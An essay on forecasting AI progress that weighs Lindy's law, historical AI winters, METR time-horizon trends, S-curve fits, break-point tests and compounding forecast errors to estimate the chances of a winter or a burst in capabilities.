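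The formula estimates when the trend in capabilities will change, and that change could be a speed-up. Alexander offers it only as a default for people who distrust detailed models of AI progress. To use it to forecast a winter, the forecaster has to assume that the funding boom is what ends. If the boom began in 2012, it is 14 years old (T = 14), and the chance that it ends within five years is 5/19, or 26%. A 2019 start gives 5/12, or 42%, and a start at ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gives 56%. Nobody can say which start date is correct, because investors and researchers became excited at different times.

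Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that "about as long again" is also ambiguous. It can mean that either the median or the mean remaining life equals the present age, but both can't be true of the same distribution. Gott's formula is the median version, and its mean is infinite. In the mean version, something of age T has a (T/(T+t))² chance of surviving t more years. Alexander writes that we might expect the trend to continue "on average" for another seven years. Taken literally, that is the mean version, which would give a 40% chance of the trend ending within two years, compared with 22% under Gott's formula.

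Ord also shows that Lindy's law does not require anything to become sturdier with age. Suppose a boom has a constant but unknown hazard rate. Each year it survives is evidence against the higher rates, so the estimated hazard falls while the real one stays the same. If the forecaster starts by treating all rates up to some maximum as equally likely, the long-run result is Gott's formula. Sevilla and Erdil's formula is the same for a record with no events, so Lindy's law amounts to counting winter onsets during the present boom and ignoring everything before it.

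### Whether the present is a random moment

Gott tested the formula on 44 plays that were running in New York on the day his 1993 paper appeared, and on the 313 world leaders then in power. He predicted with 95% confidence that each run or term would continue for between 1/39 and 39 times as long as it had already lasted. By 2016, according to Ord, 42 of the plays had closed, all within the predicted range, and about 94% of the leaders had left office within theirs.

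These tests are less demanding than they sound because the forecast ranges are so wide. Britain's Conservative government had been in power for 14 years in 1993, and an AI boom that began in 2012 is the same age in 2026. For both, the 95% range for the time remaining runs from about four months to 546 years. The Conservatives lost power 3.6 years later, so the forecast was correct, but it was too imprecise to use for planning.

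Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's reasoning holds only while the age is unknown. Half of all dogs are in the first half of their lives, so a dog picked at random has an even chance of living to twice its present age. But once we learn that the dog is twelve, we should use what we know about how long dogs live. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his department and picked the six that were over ten. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not reach twice its age, at 2:1 odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

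*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) replies that the formula works for the 24 dogs together and that the oldest six are special by definition. This is a fair defence of the formula's average success rate. But someone asking about AI has a single boom of roughly known age, which is much closer to Caves's bet.

Caves accepts the rule as the best available when nobody can identify a natural time scale. Gott accepts that data on comparable cases can narrow the range it gives. In May 1993 Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, and the formula put his remaining time in office between 3 and 4,953 days. The terms of earlier presidents narrowed that to between 72 and 4,295 days. Election rules and the odds of re-election, resignation and death narrowed it further, to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton left after 2,795 days. For the current AI boom, the natural comparison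 would be earlier ones, but only two have ended, whereas Gott had data on some 40 presidents.

Gott's formula assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment, so he would not use it at a wedding, where guests come to see the marriage begin. Forecasts of AI winters have a similar problem, because people ask for them when a new product has just caused excitement or when share prices have just fallen, as they did in November 2026. If people mostly ask when a boom looks shaky, the formula will underestimate the risk that a winter is near.

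An estimate can be too high half the time and too low half the time and still be bad. Ord shows that estimating that something will last as long again as it already has is balanced in this way for any pattern of lifespans, if someone makes the estimate once in every year of every life. That includes human lifespans, even though the estimate gives a healthy five-year-old an even chance of dying by ten.

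### Looking for a regular cycle

In *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, Chauvet (2018) argues that about every 30 years, dramatic early successes in AI bring a wave of philosophical criticism, generally followed by "a form of AI Winter". Chauvet puts the peaks of criticism around 1958, 1988 and 2018. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus led the first wave. The second included Dreyfus again, now with his brother Stuart, as well as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who attacked the neural networks of the 1980s. The third includes Gary Marcus's list of ten challenges for deep learning.

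The cycle is therefore mainly one of criticism and is only loosely linked to winters. By the usual dates, a winter began 16 years after the first peak and a year before the second. After the third, the nearest thing to a winter was the drop in investment in 2022 and 2023. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, *Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022) asked whether a new winter was coming after nearly ten years of hype.

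No winter has followed in the eight years since 2018. The claim has not strictly failed, because Chauvet set no deadline and another delay of 16 years would last until 2034, but it is too vague to be much use in a forecast.

The regular spacing is also doubtful. Chauvet's own reference list dates Dreyfus's best-known early attack, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, to 1965. If 1965 is the first peak, the gaps are 23 and 30 years. Chauvet says *Perceptrons*, which appeared in 1969, dealt the death blow to the first neural networks. If 1969 is the first peak, the gaps are 19 and 30 years.

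Two gaps are often similar by chance. If events happen at random at a constant rate, the shorter of two successive gaps is at least a fraction r of the longer one with probability (1−r)/(1+r). Gaps within 10% of each other (r = 0.9) occur 5% of the time, and gaps at least as similar as 23 and 30 years occur 13% of the time. An author who can choose between several books and reports for each peak has several chances to find similar gaps.

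Two events are even less useful for finding a cycle, because they give only one gap, with no other to compare it with. The two AI winters usually cited began 13 years apart, in 1974 and 1987. That pattern would put further winters in 2000 and 2013, but 2013 was the year after deep learning's breakthrough. To establish a period, a forecaster has to correctly predict several turns in a row, beyond those used to estimate it. Chauvet's next predicted peak is around 2048, so that test would take decades.

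### How long a winter would last

The counting formula also gives the chance that the next winter lasts longer than t years, if T is instead the total number of winter years on record and S is the number of winters that have ended. The fifteen-year winter in the table ran from 1995 to 2010 in the combined timelines that Pitkäranta and Hyvönen studied.

| Earlier winters | Winter years | Median length of the next | Chance that it lasts over ten years |
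|---|---|---|---|
| Two of six years | 12 | 3.8 years | 22% |
| One of fifteen years | 15 | 8.8 years | 46% |
| Kautz's, of 11 and 24 years | 35 | 11.2 years | 53% |

The formula gives a median below four years from two six-year winters because it assumes that a winter is as likely to end in its first year as in any other, which implies many short winters. Historians do not call a single bad year a winter, so the record leaves out short winters and the median is probably too low.

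A cruder method avoids this assumption. If the next winter is drawn from the same unknown distribution as the last two, each of the three is equally likely to be the longest. The next winter then has a one-in-three chance of lasting more than six years, close to the formula's 36%. After a single winter of fifteen years, the next has a one-in-two chance of being longer.

The two commonly recognized AI winters each lasted about six years, but two cases are weak evidence that a third would last as long. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016), which dates the winters this way, also made a falsely precise forecast that turned out badly wrong. It predicted human-level AI at the end of 2017, with a standard deviation of one year, provided nobody imposed major restrictions on research. This implied only about a 2% chance that human-level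 AI would arrive after 2019.

Private investment may also recover faster than government funding did. After its 2023 low, investment took only two years to pass its earlier peak, although this is a single case and was not a full winter.

Lindy's law doesn't help on the first day of a winter. T is then zero, so the formula gives a 100% chance that the winter will end within any period, however short. This is the same as Gott's wedding problem. The law becomes more reasonable later in a winter. After three years, if nobody understands the winter's causes, a 50% chance of at least three more years is a fair starting estimate.

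### Bursts, and the waits between them

Bursts are harder to count than winters. Epoch AI's index shows one clear speed-up, in 2024. The arrival of deep learning in 2012 is a plausible second, although the statistical evidence for it is weaker. Two bursts in 70 years would give a 16% chance of another within five years, the same as for winters. But earlier decades may have had bursts that nobody measured, so a forecaster might prefer to start in 2012. That period starts with a burst, which Sevilla and Erdil advise not counting because its presence was guaranteed. Counting only the 2024 burst gives one in 14 years, and the Jeffreys prior then gives a 37% chance of another within five years.

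If the burst that began in September 2024 is still running in December 2026, it will be 2.25 years old, and Lindy's law gives it a 47% chance of ending within two more years. Using Epoch AI's start date of April 2024 lowers that to 43%, so the disagreement over the starting month hardly affects the estimate. Both figures include cases where the burst gives way to a new trend without a slowdown.

The gaps between winters are more informative. By the usual dates, the second winter began seven years after the first ended, and 33 years have passed since the second ended. A forecaster in 1993, knowing that two winters had begun in 25 non-winter years, would have estimated a 12% chance of getting through the next 33 years without another.

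The hazard may have fallen since then, perhaps because no single agency pays for most of the research any more. There may also have been no boom to collapse for much of that time. If 1993–2012 is excluded along with the winters, the exposure falls to 39 years and the five-year chance of a winter rises to 26%, close to the figure from Kautz's dates. This seems the better count to use in 2026, since the field is now in a very large boom.

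For bursts there is a single wait, of about 12 years, and nothing to compare it with.

### What the methods would have shown in 1985 and 2010

In 1985, a forecaster who counted 1974 as the start of a winter would have had one onset in 29 years. With the Jeffreys prior, that gives a 21% chance of another by 1990. A forecaster who shared Haigh's view of the 1970s would have counted no onsets, which gives 8%. Lindy's law, applied to a boom that began in 1980, gives 50%. The 30-year cycle could not have helped, because only one of its peaks had happened.

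The winter began in 1987 by the usual dates. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) places it about five years after McDermott's 1984 warning. Either way, it fell within the five years. Ohlander put the chance of a repeat of the earlier DARPA cuts at "nil", and even 8% would have been a better forecast.

By 2010, two winters had begun in 54 years, which gives a 20% chance of another starting by 2015. Lindy's law gives 23% if the period of growth began in 1993. The 30-year cycle implied no winter before 2018. No winter had come by 2015, so all three forecasts did reasonably well. By Kautz's dates, though, the field had already been in a winter for 22 years in 2010. Lindy's law gave that winter a 19% chance of ending within five years, and it ended within two.

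One way to compare the methods is to multiply the probabilities each gave to what actually happened. Counting scores 0.21 × 0.80, or 0.17, and Lindy's law scores 0.50 × 0.77, or 0.39. But 1985 is an unfair test date because we now know a winter was about to start, so even a method that always predicts an imminent winter would look good.

Counting did better at other dates. From 2013 to 2016, when the deep-learning boom was one to four years old, Lindy's law gave it a 56% to 83% chance of ending within five years. Counting gave 18% or 19% each year, and no winter followed. Gott's assumption that we are observing a boom at a random moment is most misleading when the boom is young, so it is probably best not to use Lindy's law until a boom has lasted about a decade.

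### Which figures hold up

Estimates of the chance that a winter starts within five years are fairly consistent. The counts in the table run from 10% to 28%, and Lindy's law also gives a figure in that range if the boom is dated from 2012. A forecaster gets above 40% only by dating the boom from 2019 or later, or by using the mean version of the law. A starting estimate of 20% is within ten points of every count in the table. An estimate nearer 25% is easier to defend in 2026, because winters begin in booms.

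Estimates for longer periods are less stable. Over twenty years, the same counts give a 31% to 68% chance of another winter, so a single figure for the 2040s mostly reflects the forecaster's choice of dates. None of the methods can identify a particular year. For 2027 alone, the counts give a chance of 2% to 7%.

Estimates of how long the next winter will last depend heavily on which past winters people count, with medians from under four years to more than eleven. Under all three sets of dates, the next winter, if it comes, has at least a one-in-five chance of lasting more than a decade. A laboratory that keeps enough cash for a six-year winter because the last two were that long is taking a larger risk than it may realise.

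## Extending a trend and checking whether it has changed

Forecasts based on the number of past winters or the age of a boom use no measurements of AI itself. Extending a series of such measurements gives a more specific forecast, with a date for each level of capability. Later results well above or below the extended line are evidence of a burst or a slowdown. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, introduced the most widely used series, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

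### How METR measures the time horizon

METR gives the same tasks to AI systems and to paid specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the rest of the procedure. Each model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

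ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.7 (an invented value). The curve gives it a 67% chance of succeeding on a one-hour task, 33% on a four-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only about 30 minutes, so anyone who quotes a time horizon should say which success rate it assumes.

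A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and the others from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published shortly before METR corrected a small error in its calculations.

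| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

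The intervals widen because METR is running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated how long the rest would take. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out that November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

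### How fast the horizon is growing

METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The estimate depends on which models are included and, to a lesser extent, on which tasks they attempt.

| Models counted | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
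| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months, which is close to the 131 days in the table. Over two years, the three rates in the last column multiply the horizon by about 13, 48 and 300.

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, for example if METR's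 better engineers tended to get the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check for that.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* shows the same pattern on a separate benchmark. It estimates that time horizons double every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8), but it puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 38 hours, about three times METR's figure.

Equal steps on METR's chart may also not be equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) replaces METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The flat stretch affects the 89-day figure because GPT-4o, one of the leading models of early 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, so the next few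 doublings were relatively easy. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are both above the flat stretch, and the horizon grew from 60 to 320 minutes in the nine months between them, doubling every 113 days. Two models are limited evidence, but the flat stretch probably explains only part of the speed-up.

There is a separate dispute about how far the trend applies to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolation of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. The extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes that Naam estimates from OpenAI's data. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Naam reaches the 26.7 hours by converting scores from a different index, and because companies' internal tasks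 are messier than METR's. The gap is still a good reason to treat any prediction about research or office work as a separate forecast from that of METR's measure, with its own uncertainty.

### Why an S-curve is hard to recognise early

No quantity can grow exponentially for ever. The usual alternative is an S-curve, which starts out exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling K. In the standard version, the logistic curve, a quantity y has this growth rate:

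growth rate = r(1 − y/K)

When y is far below the ceiling K, the growth rate is almost r, the rate of the pure exponential, because y/K is close to zero. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 90% of r. The table uses an assumed initial doubling time of seven months.

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate, as a share of r | Doubling time at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 7.1 months |
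| 10% | 90% | 7.8 months |
| 25% | 75% | 9.3 months |
| 50% | 50% | 14 months |
| 75% | 25% | 28 months |

Real measurements are too noisy to reveal a 10% slowdown in growth. Such a slowdown would lengthen a doubling time of 196 days to 218 days, which is still inside METR's interval of 162 to 223 days.

Another year of data does little to distinguish exponential growth from logistic growth, which levels off at a ceiling. In twelve months the exponential grows 3.28-fold, a logistic curve that starts at 1% of its ceiling grows 3.21-fold, and one that starts at 10% grows 2.67-fold. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in a single measurement, since METR's interval for GPT-5's time horizon runs from about half the central estimate to more than twice it. Yet the curve that starts at 10% reaches half its ceiling in only 22 months, after which it can at most double.

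### The Wharton forecast

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted curve had already passed its inflection point, where it stops steepening and begins to level off, on 6 June 2025.

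A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR estimated time horizons of 86 minutes for Claude Opus 4 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, which were released on either side of the fitted inflection date, so the fit implied a ceiling of very roughly three to four hours.

The three researchers also fitted a more elaborate model, which multiplies a system's basic ability by a boost from reasoning to get its horizon. Each factor follows its own S-curve. Basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own in June 2026. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattened.

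The argument behind it is serious. When technologies multiply each other's effect, a new one can take off just as an older one levels off, and their combined effect looks like a single exponential. Growth then continues only as long as breakthroughs keep arriving, and past data can't guarantee another. Ge and colleagues also called continued exponential growth plausible, and said they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were rather than offer a rigorous one of their own.

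The next model released after the analysis overshot the simple curve, so Astral Codex Ten gives the curve first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, is at least three times the implied ceiling, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above it. In December 2025 METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 above the ceiling, at 289 minutes, but the Wharton data stopped one model earlier. That estimate was not conclusive, because its interval started at 110 minutes.

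The fitting method made such a miss more likely. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, so a 10% error on a 173-minute horizon adds about 300 to the total, while a 10% error on a four-minute horizon adds 0.16. A handful of models from 2025 therefore determined the shape of the curve. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal percentage errors equal weight. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but only the S-curve had been fitted to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair.

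The two-part model is harder to dismiss. It agreed with METR's old trend for February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded both predictions. Unlike the old trend, it predicted a plateau from the middle of 2026. METR's November update counts against that, because it found continued exponential growth on tasks a computer can check. But a few months is a short test of a forecast about the end of the decade.

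METR rejects S-curve fits because it sees no slowing in the data and because small changes in the early part of such a curve produce very different ceilings. The arithmetic above supports this, but it also means METR's data cannot rule out a ceiling ten times higher than today's best model.

### Trends that flattened

Some forecasters wrongly predicted for years that trends would flatten. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes how official energy forecasters kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off, and how the United Nations kept predicting that birth rates would stop falling in countries where they continued to fall. These examples show that the mistake is common among professionals, but they can't provide a base rate, because Alexander picked them to make a point and did not count the forecasts of flattening that came true.

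Airspeed records eventually flattened. Propeller aircraft improved until they reached their physical limits, and then turbojets took over and did the same. The last technology in Alexander's account, the ramjet, reached its limit at around 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough commercial or political reason to pay for a faster successor, so the record has stood. Fitting a single S-curve to propeller aircraft would have predicted the end of progress far too early, but extending the overall trend would eventually have predicted speeds that were much too high.

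This is close to the Wharton argument. The aircraft example also suggests looking for both technical and economic limits. An engineer could have calculated the ramjet's limit, and an economist could have asked who would pay for the next step. Nobody can yet calculate the technical limit for AI, but the economic question is easier to study because large training runs have prices. Lindy's law is the fallback when neither question can be answered.

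### Testing for a change of slope

Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. To test for a burst or a slowdown, a forecaster can fit one straight line to the data, then fit two that join at a break, and check whether the fit improves enough to justify the extra complexity. This check is needed because two lines always fit at least as well as one, even when the data are only noise.

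The Bayesian information criterion is a common way to charge for complexity. For n models and k fitted numbers it is:

n × ln(average squared error) + k × ln(n)

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) can be used to compare a single trend line with two joined lines. It penalises each extra fitted number, and a lower score is better. One line needs two fitted numbers, and two joined lines need four: a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break. Suppose two lines cut the average squared error from 0.40 to 0.24. With ten AI models, the score falls from −4.6 to −5.1, which corresponds to odds of only about 1.3 to 1 in favour of a break. With twenty AI models and the same improvement, it falls from −12.3 to −16.6, or odds of about 8 to 1. METR's 2023–2025 trend on the revised tasks is based on about a dozen AI models, so even a large change in slope can be hard to confirm.

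A forecaster can also compare the intervals for the doubling time in different periods. On METR's revised tasks, the interval since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, just below the 162 to 223 days for the whole period since 2019. On the old tasks, the recent interval is 129 to 211 days and overlaps heavily with the one for the whole period. This is not a proper test, because both samples include the newer models, but it shows that the strength of the evidence for a speed-up depended on METR's choice of tasks.

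Epoch AI applies a stricter test by checking which curve best predicts later results, since a curve that only fits noise will predict badly. The speed-up it found in the Epoch Capabilities Index and two other measures is the best public evidence that a burst began in 2024. The burst may not last. *METR Time Horizons* also reports a break in 2024, but predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of compute and developers can no longer expand it so quickly.

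It is much less clear whether a further burst began in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company from the inside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The measure is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

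The choice of baseline matters too. March 2024 is six months before the first reasoning models, so the comparison period includes some of the slower era. If Anthropic had followed Epoch AI's public figures (6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 after), its average over the 19 months would have been about 11.5 points a year. Doubling that gives 23 points a year, only 1.6 times the rate already reached with reasoning models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the baseline as the twelve months before October 2025, which would exclude the slower era.

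Google DeepMind, however, reported in the same month that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra compute and organisational investment. Both reports could be right, since the companies use different indexes and may be progressing at different speeds. A forecaster who wants one number for the whole field should give some weight to each report, and more to any result that outsiders can reproduce.

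Recent changes in a trend are the hardest to confirm. Suppose an index normally rises 14 points a year and individual models scatter around the trend by about 3 points. If the pace doubles, the extra gain after three months is 3.5 points, which a single good model could produce by chance. After six months it is 7 points, more than twice the usual scatter. If the pace halves instead, the shortfall takes about a year to reach 7 points. A slowdown of this kind therefore takes longer to notice than a burst, and someone who waits for clear evidence will recognize it many months after it began.

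### Sudden jumps

A trend can also jump to a new level and then continue at its old pace. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term future of AI, reported on such jumps in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The group measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it added beyond what the trend predicted, and called it large if it added more than 100 years.

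Of the technological trends that the group examined, 53% had a jump of some kind, and 32% had at least one large jump that was well supported by the data. Ten events caused these large jumps, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the discovery in the 1980s of a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than its predecessors.

The group searched for trends likely to contain jumps, so 32% is at best an upper limit for a randomly chosen trend. Many of the trends also cover centuries. Large, well-supported jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.001 per trend per year, which gives about a 1% chance over a decade.

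A large jump in a fast-moving field can look small when it is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Extending the seven-month trend from Claude Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about 6.9 hours for February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and the difference equals only five to six months of progress at the old rate. A ten-year jump would require 17 extra doublings, which would turn a five-hour horizon into about 75 years of non-stop work. The group didn't set out to count jumps of one or two years, so we can learn little about them from the historical record, even though they would matter a great deal for AI.

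### How forecast errors grow

Even a trend that never bends becomes harder to predict further ahead. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied 53 technologies, mostly through their costs. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it moves by a constant amount plus a random shock that later years do not undo. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m years of data and the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the error τ years ahead is:

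σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated slope, whose effect grows in proportion to how far ahead the forecast reaches. The second term is larger once the forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back.

Applying this to the time horizon requires a value for σ. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These correspond to 1.7, 2.0 and 2.7 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The historical figure is an average over several years, which hides some variation, so 0.6 is a reasonable guess for σ.

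This forecast starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025, with seven years of data and a doubling time of 196 days. Three years ahead, the central forecast is 5.6 doublings, or about 255 hours. The standard deviation of the error is 0.6 × √(3 + 9/7), or 1.24 doublings. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, which is about two doublings, or a factor of four. It runs from about 62 to 1,050 hours, or from a week and a half to six months of full-time work. One year ahead, the same method gives a 90% interval of 9 to 40 hours.

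These intervals are probably too narrow. Farmer and Lafond found that good years tend to follow good years, and with the correlation they estimated, the three-year factor rises from four to about six. Cotra's experience also suggests that the intervals are too narrow. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, a little above the old trend, but by March she considered that much too conservative.

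The formula also assumes that the underlying rate stays the same. With the 131-day doubling time, the three-year forecast is about 1,750 hours, which is outside the interval calculated from the 196-day doubling time. Whether the trend changed in 2023 or 2024 therefore matters more than the random variation the formula allows for. A forecaster who is unsure can calculate both intervals and average them, weighted by how likely each rate seems.

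A change in the rate from an outside cause would have a similar effect. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume growth in the horizon is proportional to growth in compute. Under that assumption, if OpenAI's compute grew only as fast as the company was then projecting, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029.

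## Modelling inputs that multiply and feed back

Forecasters who model the causes of progress can predict a change before it affects the measurements, which they can't do by extending a trend line. That is why OpenAI's compute plans led to a different forecast from METR's trend. But forecasters then have to estimate compute, algorithms and other inputs separately, and the errors in those estimates multiply.

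### How errors multiply

Cotra describes AI capability in terms of "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A developer with three times another's compute and methods twice as efficient has six times the effective compute. This interaction is non-linear because the effect of one input depends on the level of the other, so the same improvement in methods adds more effective compute for a developer with more chips.

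Suppose a forecaster expects compute and algorithms each to improve tenfold by the end of 2029, with a 90% interval of fivefold to twentyfold for each. Each estimate is uncertain by a factor of 2, and the central forecast for effective compute is a hundredfold improvement. If the two errors always go the same way, the interval for effective compute runs from 25-fold to 400-fold, a factor of 4 in each direction.

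If the errors are independent, they will rarely both be at the same extreme. The errors add on a logarithmic scale, and the sum of two independent errors with the same standard deviation has a standard deviation √2 times as large. The combined factor is 2^√2, or about 2.7, so the interval runs from about 38 to 267.

The assumption that inputs are independent matters more as the number of inputs grows. The table shows the combined uncertainty factor when each input is uncertain by a factor of 2.

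| Number of inputs | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Errors that move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 15 | 32 |

Errors in AI forecasts are probably positively correlated, because the same money pays for chips, researchers and data. But a chip shortage can push researchers towards methods that need fewer chips, and errors that offset each other narrow the forecast's range.

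Some inputs are also uncertain by more than a factor of 2. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3.5 each year, but their 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 37. Over two years, the low end gives roughly a fourfold gain and the high end more than a thousandfold.

### Waiting for the scarcest input

Multiplying inputs implies that more of one can make up for less of another. Sometimes it can't, and in the extreme case output depends only on the scarcest input. Suppose a technology needs three inputs, at levels 8, 8 and 1. Its output is 1, and raising either of the first two changes nothing. When the third input reaches 8, output rises eightfold, although the other two have not changed for years. Someone who watched only the output would see a long plateau and then a burst.

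Image recognition improved sharply in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the right category was not among its five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) reported an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning error rate had fallen only from about 28% to 26% between 2010 and 2011.

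Most of the Toronto network's method was old, combining backpropagation with the general kind of network that Bell Laboratories had used on handwritten digits. But it had 60 million adjustable weights, and a network that large simply memorises a small collection of pictures. The ImageNet project, led by Fei-Fei Li, had released a large collection of labelled photographs in 2009, and the contest supplied 1.2 million of them for training.

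The chips came from the video-game industry. In 2007 Nvidia released software that let programmers use its graphics chips for general calculation, and two of its gaming cards later trained the Toronto network in five to six days. Assuming ordinary processors were 20 times slower, one training run would have taken nearly four months, and researchers need many runs to get a network working.

The case fits the bottleneck model only roughly. All three inputs were available by 2009, but the jump came three years later, so the model gives the earliest possible date rather than the likely one. The network also used some newer techniques, such as randomly switching off units during training to discourage memorising. A forecaster in 2009 would also have had to know which old method to watch, when most of the field had given up on neural networks.

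Bottlenecks also affect what happens after a winter. Leicht (2024) argues in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that computing power, energy and skilled people keep accumulating during a plateau, so progress can be explosive once a new method or new money arrives. Assuming a dollar buys 35% more compute each year, it buys six times as much after a six-year winter and about 90 times as much after fifteen years.

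Those figures depend on somebody continuing to pay for better chips. Before 2012, gamers paid for them regardless of how AI was doing. AI companies are now such important customers for the most advanced chips that a winter would probably slow chip progress too, making the burst afterwards smaller.

### What happens if compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues start from two observations. OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute used for training, E the compute used for experiments, and A the gain from better algorithms. The time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C. If it follows a power law, so that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same amount, then:

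growth of Y = ε × (growth of A + growth of C)

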